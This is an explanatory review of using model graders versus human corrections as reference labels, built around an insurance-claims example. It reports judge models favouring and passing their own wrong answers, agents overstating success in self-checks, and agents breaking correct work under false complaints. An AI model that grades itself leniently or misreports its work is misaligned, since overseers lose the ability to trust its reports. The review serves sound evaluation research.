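# Human Corrections as Ground Truth, and the Risk of a Model Grading Its Own Work

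## What makes a label independent of the model

A reference label is the answer that an evaluator scores an AI model's output against. The model's measured accuracy is the share of its outputs that match their labels. Practitioners often call these labels "ground truth", although the person or system that produces a label can get it wrong.

Labels can come from the model itself, another model, or people. In self-grading, the model marks its own outputs right or wrong, or a second copy of the same model does. A large language model (LLM) that scores outputs, whether its own or another model's, is a judge model. A person who answers the question without seeing the model's output gives a blind label. A person who fixes the errors in the model's output, called the draft, gives a correction, and the corrected version serves as the label. An organization whose staff already check drafts before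 they go out gets corrections at little extra cost.

Suppose an insurer's model reads 1,000 letters from customers. For each letter, it decides yes or no on whether the policy covers the claim and writes a short explanation. 200 of the decisions are wrong, so the model's accuracy is 80%, but the insurer doesn't know this and wants labels to measure it. For simplicity, assume the correct answer is yes for half of the letters and the model errs equally often on both halves.

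### A label is a measurement

Survey researchers have long treated a respondent's answer as a reading of some true value plus an error. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, carry this idea over to the labels that people give to data. In their model a label is a sum:

label = true answer + difficulty of the item + habits of the annotator + circumstances of the moment

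Difficulty comes from the item itself. Their example is the sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", which could mean that either the bird or the cage talks, so even careful, skilled readers can get it wrong. Habits are an annotator's consistent tendencies. For example, someone without medical training will get the same kind of medical claim wrong every time. Circumstances such as fatigue or noise make one person label the same item differently on different days. At the insurer, examples of the three would be a badly drafted exclusion clause, a reviewer who reads every exclusion strictly, and the last hour of a shift.

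Raters' scoring habits can change the result of an evaluation. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reanalyzes scores that 15 trained raters gave machine-written news summaries for OpenAI, using seven-point scales. Some raters were consistently lenient, others were consistently severe, and one kept to the middle of the scale. Adjusting the scores for these habits changed the ranking of the summarization systems.

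All this assumes that a true answer exists. Chew and colleagues allow for tasks, such as judging hate speech, where the true label may differ from one annotator to the next. The insurer's yes/no decision mostly avoids this problem because the policy wording determines the answer. The written explanation is harder to label, since two competent reviewers can disagree about whether it is good enough.

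### The definition

Medical regulators faced the problem of fallible labels well before AI evaluators did, because a new diagnostic test has to be compared with another method that also makes errors. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), written for makers of such tests, defines a reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition, applied without regard to the new test's result. Statisticians add a stricter requirement, which concerns the errors themselves rather than the procedure.

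A labeller is independent of a model if, given the true answer, the labeller's errors are unrelated to the model's errors. In symbols, with L for the labeller's answer, M for the model's and T for the truth:

P(L, M | T) = P(L | T) × P(M | T)

A label is independent of the model, given the true answer, if the labeller is wrong equally often on the letters the model got right and on those it got wrong. This must hold separately for letters whose true answer is yes and letters whose true answer is no. The definition includes "given the true answer" because any two competent readers will agree on most letters simply by reading the policy correctly, and that agreement does no harm.

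Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, trace the condition to a 1979 model by Dawid and Skene. Dawid and Skene's model lets labellers differ in accuracy but rules out any shared source of error. Egami and Shin point out that some documents may be harder for every language model. The insurer's badly drafted clause, for example, can mislead both the model and a blind reviewer. Blind review therefore removes one cause of shared errors but leaves others. Egami and Shin use a weaker condition, which requires errors to be unrelated only among texts that are alike in observed features such as difficulty.

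### Why it matters more than accuracy

Suppose a model answers a yes/no question about each of 1,000 letters and gets 800 right. Reviewer A labels all the letters blind, gets 90% right, and errs at random. A disagrees with the model on 80 of the 800 letters it got right. A also mislabels 20 of the 200 letters the model got wrong, and those labels match the model's because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer. A and the model agree on 720 + 20 = 740 letters, so the model's measured accuracy is 74%, while its true accuracy is 80%.

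Reviewer B is also right 90% of the time, but all 100 of B's errors fall among the 200 letters that the model got wrong. B and the model agree on 800 + 100 = 900 letters, so the measured accuracy is 90%. A and B are equally accurate, but their scores are 16 points apart, one below the model's true accuracy of 80% and one above it. A more accurate reviewer does not necessarily produce a more accurate score. A reviewer who is right 93% of the time, and whose 70 errors all coincide with the model's, produces a score of 87%, which is further from the truth than A's 74%.

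The insurer can repair the damage that A does. If an independent labeller has accuracy *a* on both kinds of letter, and the model's true accuracy is *m*, then

measured accuracy = (1 − *a*) + (2*a* − 1) × *m*

With *a* = 0.9, a true improvement of ten points raises the score by eight, so scores move closer to 50% but the ranking of models stays the same. Anyone who knows *a* can also calculate the true accuracy from the score, and (0.74 − 0.10) / 0.80 correctly gives 0.80. The same calculation on B's labels gives (0.90 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 1.00, even though the model made 200 wrong decisions. Independent labels still need some accuracy, because every model scores about 50% against labels chosen by coin flip.

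*Assessing Diagnostic Tests* reports that unreliable expert readings, left uncorrected, make a diagnostic test look worse than it is. Errors that the test shares with its reference make it look better, as in an example constructed in *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang and colleagues, 2015). The reference there is blood culture, which finds only about half of typhoid infections but hardly ever raises a false alarm. If the errors are independent, a new test that detects 80% of infections also measures at 80% against blood culture. But if the new test misses only infections that the culture also misses, it measures at 100%, because the comparison counts only the infections that the culture found.

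Correction methods that assume the test and the reference err independently fail in the way the calculation for B suggests. In the simulations of *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, every method compared performed poorly when those errors were correlated. Still, according to *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, wrongly assuming independence does much less harm than treating an imperfect test as infallible. Collecting more data does not solve the problem. With 100,000 letters, the insurer would still get B's 90%, only with a narrower margin of error, and the FDA warns that adding subjects does not reduce bias.

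Comparisons between models are more robust. The simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* produced strong bias in the difference between two tests only when one test's errors correlated strongly with those of the reference and the other's did not. Suppose the insurer tries a new model that is right 85% of the time and whose errors are independent of B's. Against B's labels, the new model scores 78% and the old model 90%, so the old model appears to lead by 12 points even though it is less accurate.

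Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, also found that the pattern of errors mattered more than the error rate when labels feed a statistical analysis. They simulated 10,000 patient records in which a drug raises the risk of a side effect, with a true coefficient of 1.0. A labeller that was 85% accurate and erred at random led to an estimate of 0.62. A labeller that was 93.6% accurate but missed side effects mostly in treated patients led to 0.37, and one that was 93.8% accurate but missed them mostly in untreated patients led to 1.43. These errors depended on treatment rather than on another model's mistakes, but in either case a labeller with higher overall accuracy can produce a worse estimate.

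### How labels lose their independence

When a model grades its own work, whatever led it to misread a clause can also lead it to approve the misreading. This can happen even without self-preference, the tendency of a judge model to favour its own outputs. Two different models can share errors because they learned from much the same text. A reviewer who sees the draft before forming an opinion may drift towards it, an effect called anchoring. If someone checks only the letters on which the model seemed unsure, its confident mistakes are still counted as correct.

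Different models make some different mistakes, but their errors are not necessarily independent. Yang and Wang compared models on MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and found that even those with accuracy above 60% gave different answers on 16% to 38% of the questions. If two models each answered 70% of questions correctly and their errors were unrelated, they would disagree on at least 42% of them. For disagreement to be as low as 16%, both would have to be right more than 90% of the time. Less accurate pairs that disagree that rarely must therefore share many errors. Egami and Shin accordingly advise drawing labels from different model families. They also caution that a majority vote among several models may reduce errors on individual items but does not justify treating the winning label as error-free.

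### Agreement, and agreement beyond chance

The insurer cannot look up which letters a labeller got wrong, so it will be tempted to check labellers against one another. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of letters on which two labellers give the same answer. Its weakness is that two people who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the statistician Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts this chance agreement:

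kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each labeller says yes. If both say yes half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50%. If both say yes nine times in ten, it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Pair (1,000 letters) | Both yes | Both no | Differ | Agreement | By chance | Kappa |
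|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and reviewer A (unrelated errors) | 370 | 370 | 260 | 74% | 50% | 0.48 |
| Model and reviewer B (shared errors) | 450 | 450 | 100 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| Two reviewers, where each says yes to 90% of letters | 850 | 50 | 100 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |

The last row shows why kappa is useful. The two reviewers agree on 90% of the letters, but when one says no, the other agrees only half the time.

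Such lopsided data is common. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) covers four studies in which fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. Human coders agreed on more than 85% of the texts, but Krippendorff's alpha, a related chance-corrected measure, stayed below 0.45. Judge models show the same pattern. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee Generalizable Results* (2025), three of them annotated the same answers under identical prompts. They agreed often on one category because nearly every label was "false", and kappa averaged 0.118 across all comparisons.

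In a 2012 introduction to kappa for medical researchers, McHugh notes that the statistic's correction for chance agreement assumes that labellers guess on every item, which trained people do not do. The FDA discourages relying on any single figure for overall agreement and recommends reporting agreement on positives and negatives separately.

Neither measure can show that two labellers are right. Percent agreement counts every shared error as a success, so McHugh is mistaken to read it as the percentage of the data that is correct. In the FDA's words, "Two tests could agree and both be wrong." Cohen, whom McHugh quotes, wrote that in the typical situation "there is no criterion for the 'correctness' of judgments". Correcting for chance does not help, because a shared misreading does not come from guessing. In the table, A and B are equally accurate, yet kappa with the model is 0.48 for A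 and 0.80 for B. An insurer that chose its labeller by agreement with the model would therefore choose B, whose labels hide half of the model's errors. Two human reviewers who learned the job from the same outdated manual could also reach a kappa near 1 and misjudge the same letters.

A single labeller's consistency is also an unreliable guide to whether its labels are correct. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) had a judge model grade 2,160 customer-service conversations handled by AI agents, twice each. The judge, a small model that had played the agent in half of the conversations, repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but matched the benchmark's own scoring 56.2% of the time. The benchmark compares the final state of the database with a known correct result. Im also had two people label 120 of the conversations without seeing any automatic verdict, then checked the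 judge against their reconciled labels. With the results weighted to represent the full set, the judge had wrongly passed 39.9% of all conversations and wrongly failed 1.8%, going by the human labels.

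## The view that a model should not grade its own work

Without an answer key, a model can only check a decision about a letter by making the decision again and comparing the two. A reader commenting on *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that two copies of one model will give more similar answers than two different models, so a copy is more likely to mark the other's answer correct. The commenter expected the same of a person who answers one question twice.

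On this view, whatever made the model err also makes it miss the error. If the insurer's model counts flooding as "storm damage" when it decides on a claim, it will probably do the same when it checks the decision.

The usual reply is that checking is easier than solving. A solution to an equation can take many steps to find but only one substitution to check. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) accepts this for equations but argues that questions about images often have no such shortcut, because the checker must find the same detail the first answer depended on. The insurer's letters seem closer to the images, since checking a reading of an exclusion clause means reading the clause again.

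### How far self-grading can inflate a score

Suppose the insurer has its model grade all 1,000 decisions, and the model passes 780 of the 800 right ones and 140 of the 200 wrong ones. It reports 920 passes, or 92% accuracy, where the truth is 80%. The size of the gap depends on two counts:

reported accuracy − true accuracy = (wrong decisions passed − right decisions failed) / all decisions

Here that is (140 − 20) / 1,000, or 12 points. The grader otherwise looks competent, since it judges 84% of the decisions correctly and 60 of its 80 rejections are real errors. But its false pass rate is 70%, which makes a pass almost uninformative. Of the decisions that pass, 85% are right, compared with 80% of all decisions.

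If staff fix the 60 errors that the model flagged, true accuracy rises only to 86%. The model passed the other 140 errors, so the same check would probably miss them again.

### Evidence that models pass their own errors

Jin and colleagues tested six small vision models on five sets of questions about medical images. Each model answered the questions, and a fresh copy of the model then judged each answer without seeing the reference answer. The copies accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers.

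A model may accept many of its own wrong answers simply because it is lenient towards every model. To test this, the researchers had each of the six models judge wrong answers from all six, without telling it which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how easy each model's errors were to accept, they found that the odds of a judge accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times higher when it had written the answer itself. A judge that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

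A further experiment suggests that repeated misreading, rather than self-preference, explains that result. Jin and colleagues had the models solve the questions again with the original answer hidden, so the models could not favour it. Where the original answer was wrong, the new one repeated the error, or was compatible with it, in 79.0% of cases. The exact rates may not carry over to other tasks, since the models were small and, in the researchers' comparison, false pass rates were 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on general ones.

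Graders that can run tests do better. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer's command line. They scored each agent's first complete solution with the benchmark's official checker and compared that score with the result of the agent's own check. The agents almost always checked their work. Their checks exposed 61.43% of the wrong solutions, and 92.65% of the errors they reported were real. Still, only 51.52% of the solutions that passed the agent's own check were right.

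That last figure depends heavily on how many solutions were wrong to begin with. The agents' checks passed 90.25% of correct solutions. At the insurer, a grader with these rates would pass 722 right decisions and about 77 wrong ones. It would correctly report 80% accuracy, but only because the 77 missed errors happen to nearly cancel the 78 right decisions it rejected. The same grader would report about 64% for a model that is right half the time and 88% for one that is right 95% of the time. So self-grading does not always inflate the score, but even when the score is correct, the grader may have passed dozens of wrong decisions.

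### A judge from another developer

Using another company's model as the grader helps only to the extent that the two models make mistakes on different letters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake on multiple-choice questions, using data from two public leaderboards. On the first, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% for random choice among the wrong options. On the second, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

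Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer made more similar errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The researchers also had some models act as judges, using their answers as the key for grading the others. Each judge inflated the scores of models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer. It lowered the scores of more accurate models because it counted their correct answers as wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

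A yes/no decision has only one wrong answer, so the insurer needs to know whether the two models err on the same letters. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure that covers this, a variant of kappa that calculates expected agreement from the two models' accuracy. Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from a smaller model in its own family and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and Llama scored 51%. In a separate comparison of 130 models, the mistakes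 of different developers' models became more alike as accuracy rose.

Models released since then show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three developers, on choosing the better of two responses in 400 pairs from a test set for judge models. Each judge was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At an error rate of 8%, two independent judges would both err on about 0.6% of the pairs. A rate 7.7 times as high is about 5%, so when one judge was wrong, another was also wrong roughly 60% of the time. In a larger group of six leading models, the average error correlation was 0.42 between developers, about the same as the 0.40 among three Google models. A correlation of 0 would mean unrelated errors, and 1 would mean identical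 ones.

To see how this could affect the insurer's score, suppose a judge model from another developer decides 92% of letters correctly and its errors correlate at 0.42 with those of the insurer's model.

| Grader (true accuracy 80%) | Right decisions passed, of 800 | Wrong decisions passed, of 200 | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 780 | 140 | 92% |
| Another developer's model, correlated errors | 782 | 62 | 84% |
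| Another developer's model, independent errors | 736 | 16 | 75% |

Under these assumptions, the outside judge misses fewer than half as many errors as the self-grader. But correcting for a labeller's known accuracy recovers the true 80% only from the independent judge's 75%. The same correction raises the correlated judge's 84% to 91%.

Adding judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The reference label was the majority view of 100 people. The nine models were all wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Kohli estimates that the panel provided as much information as 2.2 independent judges. Its majority vote was right on 72.0% of the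 items, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Even when the models were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

Errors in the reference labels may account for some of this overlap. When a reference label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly is marked wrong. For judges that match the reference 92% of the time, a few percent of bad labels could explain a large part of their shared "errors". Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels at random barely changed the correlation, but that result is for ten weaker judges that erred on more than a third of the pairs. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes errors that LLM judges share with a cheaper, faster kind of automatic grader. It lists possible causes, including shared training, unstated conventions and disagreement among the human raters, but could not separate them with its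 data.

Strong judges also make mistakes that differ from one another's. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), a manual review of errors found that GPT-5.4 was too strict on coding tasks, where it often treated optional conditions as requirements. On research tasks it was more lenient and often accepted near-matches, while Claude Opus 4.7 stayed strict about facts and formatting. A model from a second developer will therefore catch some errors that the first model passes, but its approval is still weaker evidence than approval from an equally accurate independent reader.

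### Asking a model to correct itself

If a model could recognize its own errors, it should be able to fix them when asked to look again. Huang, Chen and colleagues found that the models of the time could not do this (*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, 2023). They asked each model to answer a question, review its answer and answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round because it replaced many correct answers with wrong ones.

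Earlier studies had reported gains from the same procedure. Huang and colleagues traced those gains to the use of correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. This raised GPT-3.5's mathematics score from 75.9% to 84.3%, but the models could not identify which answers needed changing without the correct answers.

Later work shows that part of this failure was a habit that training can change. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own answer. Across 14 models not trained in extended reasoning, the success rate for correcting the error was on average 64.5% lower when it appeared in the model's own answer. Adding "Wait" after the error removed most of the gap. Tsui found that such correction words were rare in ordinary training examples but common in those generated by reasoning models.

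Errors that the models had made naturally were harder for them to catch. Even when Tsui presented these errors as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, perhaps because they lacked the knowledge to see the rest. This result fits the argument against self-grading better than the results for planted errors do, since a planted error need not come from the model's own misunderstanding.

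The flat claim that models cannot correct themselves is now out of date. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, repeated the exercise with newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Haiku 4.5. On logic puzzles where the model can test a solution against explicit conditions, a second look removed an average of 66% of the errors. The gains were much smaller on tasks without such a test:

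- On open-ended reasoning questions, Gemini 3 Pro Preview improved from 80.9% to 82.3%. It fixed about a tenth of its errors.
- On expert-level multiple-choice questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong. The net gain was not statistically significant.

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) also reports gains from self-correction, which were steadier when the models could consult outside sources. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), training even small models to check their own solutions made them much better at it. The insurer's task probably includes both kinds of question. A model can check whether a loss occurred within the policy period by comparing two dates, but it has no such test for what an ambiguous exclusion means.

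More capable models do not necessarily correct a larger share of their errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that weaker models fixed their errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one, and proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors that resist correction. Stav and colleagues suggest that strong models may also gain little from self-correction because they already fix errors while reasoning. In either case, the errors left in the final answer are the ones the model is least likely to catch by checking again.

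A changed answer does not prove that the first one was wrong, either. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, falsely told agents running on 14 recent models that their correctly completed work was causing a problem. The agents could not verify the complaint locally. The worst-performing model damaged the correct work in 60.06% of its runs. An insurer that asks its model "Are you sure?" may therefore learn more about how the model responds to pressure than about the letter.

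### Stated confidence as a self-grade

A model can also grade itself by saying how likely its answer is to be right. It is well calibrated if these figures match the results, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. A common measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups by stated confidence and takes the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group. Another is the Brier score:

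Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower scores are better. If the insurer's model assigns 92% confidence to every letter, its calibration error is 12 points and its Brier score is 0.174. If it assigns 80% to every letter, its calibration error is zero and its Brier score is 0.160. But the 80% figure is no better at showing which 200 decisions are wrong, because every letter still gets the same confidence.

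A third metric, AUROC, measures that ability. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Both versions of the insurer's model score 0.5, the same as guessing. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra select open mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, then attempt 87 of them. Its forecasts reached an AUROC of 0.714, so they carried information about which attempts would succeed but still ranked many pairs in the wrong order.

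Current models differ widely in calibration. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was nearly calibrated under clean conditions and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that most models were least reliable at their highest confidence level. GPT-5.2 was an exception, with an error of 0.8 points at that level, against 5 for Claude 4.5 Opus and 12 for Gemini 3.1.

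A more accurate model is not always better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Two models had better Brier scores than the human tester, while several did worse than a baseline that guessed at random with matching confidence. Reasoning models seem to be better calibrated than others. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), the correlation between stated confidence and the chance of being right averaged 0.94 for five reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. Training aimed at calibration also helps. After the training described in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), most of a model's remaining errors came with low confidence.

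These results weaken the claim that a model's confidence is no guide to whether it is right. The insurer still needs labels, because measuring calibration means comparing the model's confidence with whether its answers were right. Good calibration on a public test also does not guarantee good calibration on insurance letters. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found that overconfidence varied between question sets and grew as questions became harder. A model that is well calibrated on routine claims could therefore be overconfident about disputed exclusions, where it is more likely to make errors.

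## The view that model graders are usable if they are checked

Supporters of judge models can accept that models share errors and still think judges are worth using. They argue that checking an answer can take less skill than producing it, and that people are too slow, costly and inconsistent to check everything. They add that anyone with a sample of trusted labels can measure a judge's faults and decide whether those faults matter.

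### When checking is easier than producing

Substituting a proposed solution into an equation takes one step, however long the solution took to find. A grader could therefore reliably grade answers to problems it could not solve.

Rejecting an answer can be easier than confirming one. For example, a grader can reject the approval of an insurance claim just by finding that the policy ended before the loss, but to confirm an approval, it has to rule out every exclusion.

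The size of the advantage depends on what the grader can check against. Formal proofs are the best case. A program can check that each step of a proof in a formal language such as Lean follows from the earlier ones, no matter who or what wrote the proof. People only have to check that the formal statement means what they intended.

Program tests are weaker because they cover only the behaviour that someone thought to test. The command-line agents that Luo and colleagues studied ran their own checks and still missed almost four in ten of their wrong solutions. Im applied an even simpler check, which needs no model, to the customer-service conversations. A conversation passes if the agent changed the company's database when the task called for a change and left it alone otherwise. In the 120 conversations that two people had labelled, the check caught all 11 forbidden changes, such as cancelling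 a booking against the airline's policy. But the labellers found a wrong decision about changing the data in 53 conversations, and the check missed 29 of them. In 25 of those 29, the agent made an expected change with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

A source document might seem to help a grader as much as a test does, since the grader can look up the rule. Im tried giving judge models the company's full policy.

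| Grader | Agreement with human labels on whether the agent handled the request correctly | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Fully correct conversations failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 60% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 62% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 58% | 0 | 40 |
| Check for expected changes | 77% | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's own scoring | 82% | 0 | 9 |

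The policy made almost no difference to the small model, but it made the stronger one so strict that it marked most of the correct conversations as failures. Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as the check for expected changes, and the difference was not statistically significant. But the check needs someone to specify in advance which requests call for a change.

Applying a policy was hard for people too. At first, the two labellers agreed in 65% of conversations on whether the agent had complied with it. After they met to settle the criterion, they agreed in 74%, with a kappa of only 0.306. GPT-4.1-mini matched their final labels in 67% of conversations, while always answering "complied" would have matched 69%. The insurer's letters raise the same difficulty, since the policy wording is available but someone still has to interpret it.

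For some outputs there is nothing to check against, so the grader has to decide what counts as good. The insurer's written explanations come close to this. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Koutcheme and colleagues in which GPT-4 judged feedback on programming exercises. Its kappa with human experts was 0.48 on whether the feedback identified every problem, 0.40 on whether it avoided inventing problems and 0.22 on whether it found at least one. GPT-4 was also more generous than the experts. The model is now old, but the task shows why we cannot assume that "checking is easier" when the standard is a matter of judgement.

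### The cost and consistency of people

Judge models are cheap. Im paid $5.10 for GPT-4.1-mini to grade all 2,160 conversations with the policy included, or about a quarter of a cent each. By comparison, an insurance reviewer who takes five minutes per letter would need 83 hours to review 1,000 letters.

Human review can also delay the work it is supposed to check. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic because its Claude models write so much of the code. The company also monitors its AI agents on a scale that people could not match. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026. One automated system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 a week reach a person.

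People also disagree with one another. Im's two labellers judged whether the agent in each conversation handled the request correctly, complied with the policy, and made the right decision about changing the data. They gave different yes/no answers to at least one of these questions in 62 of the 120 conversations, and settled those cases together. An insurer that pays one reviewer to label each letter would not see such disagreements, but they would still affect its score.

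### How often judge models agree with people

Judge models became popular after Zheng, Chiang and colleagues published *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* in 2023. GPT-4 and human judges compared pairs of answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up. When both preferred one answer over the other, GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

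A judge that matches or exceeds the rate at which people agree with each other may be more or less accurate than they are, so this result does not prove that a judge is as good as a person, though it is often read that way. Suppose two insurance reviewers are each right on 90% of letters and their errors are independent, so they agree on 82%. A judge that is right on 95%, with independent errors, agrees with either reviewer on 86%. But a judge that repeats all of one reviewer's errors and adds 40 of its own per 1,000 letters agrees with that reviewer on 96%, even though it is right on only 86%.

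The MT-Bench figure also concerns preferences between two answers, and agreement can be much lower when the judge must say whether a task was done correctly. In Im's sample, the two people agreed on this question in 84% of conversations, with a kappa of 0.69. GPT-5.6 Sol matched their final labels on 74%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the sample deliberately included different patterns of disagreement between graders and Im weighted the judge's figure to represent all 2,160 conversations. Still, the gap suggests that a leading 2026 model grades this task less reliably than a person. Im also cites work by Advani (2026) on 9,876 conversations from the same benchmark, where judges picked out the failures with an AUROC of at most 0.65.

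A judge can get the average right and still be wrong about many individual outputs. The agents handled about 57% of conversations correctly, according to the human labels. GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts in Im's main experiment would have put the figure at 95%, because nearly all its errors were wrongful passes. GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly passed 13.1% of conversations and wrongly failed 13.2%. The errors nearly cancelled out, so its verdicts would have put the figure at 57%, even though 26% of them were wrong. A judge like this could help the insurer estimate its model's accuracy, but staff could not rely on its verdicts to decide which letters to send.

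As with the command-line agents' checks of their own work, wrong passes and wrong fails cancel out only at some true success rates. If the agents had handled 90% of conversations correctly and GPT-5.6 Sol had judged successes and failures as reliably as before, it would have reported about 72%. An insurer can use a judge's measured error rates to correct a score statistically, but only if those rates still hold for the outputs being scored. The rates can change easily. In the tests with and without the policy, the same model wrongly failed 11 of the 55 fully correct conversations with one prompt and 40 with the other. A new judge, prompt or type of letter therefore needs a new check against human labels.

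Rankings can be more robust than scores, because a judge that is equally lenient to every model leaves their order unchanged. But the order can reverse when the leniency is uneven. Suppose the insurer's current model, which is right 80% of the time, gives itself 92%, as in the earlier example. It then grades a new model that is right 85% of the time, passing 98% of the new model's right decisions and 31% of its wrong ones. The new model scores 88% and appears worse.

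In Goel and colleagues' study, the judge Qwen2.5-72B ranked a smaller model from its own family above Llama-3.1-70B, although the answer key ranked Llama higher. Judges' rankings can also differ substantially from human rankings. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge one another's answers to 100 open-ended prompts, and the judges' ratings had an average correlation of 0.65 with human rankings.

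### What the usual safeguards remove

The simplest safeguard is to use a judge from another model family. This removes any advantage an output gets because the judge wrote it, and it reduces shared errors, although errors that both families make will remain. In the earlier insurance example, it cut the number of wrong decisions the judge passed from 140 to 62.

A model's score also depends on how strict the judge is, so it can change when the judge does, even if the model stays the same. On 500 prompts from ArenaHard, a public test set, Zhang and colleagues compared each model's rating of its own answers with the average rating from the other judges. GLM-4-Flash rated itself 90% higher than the others did, while GPT-4o rated itself 38% lower. These models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the sizes of these gaps may be out of date. The insurer should compare two models only using scores from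 the same judge, and check that the judge treats both alike.

A panel of judges can average out such individual habits. How much it helps depends on how strongly the judges' errors are correlated. If *n* judges are equally accurate and every pair has error correlation *r*, the panel's average is as precise as that of this many independent judges:

effective number of judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

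Nine judges with a correlation of 0.4 are equivalent to about 2.1 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation close to this among leading models, and Kohli estimated that a real panel of nine was equivalent to 2.2. At a correlation of 0.4, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 2.5 independent judges.

Zhang and colleagues tried to improve on simply averaging a panel's judgments. Their method turns each judge's choices between pairs of answers into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. A small neural network adjusts how much each choice changes the ratings, taking into account how closely each answer resembles what the judge itself would have written. The researchers trained the network to bring every judge's ratings closer to the panel's average. The method uses no human labels, and on the 100 open-ended prompts it raised the average correlation with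 human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81.

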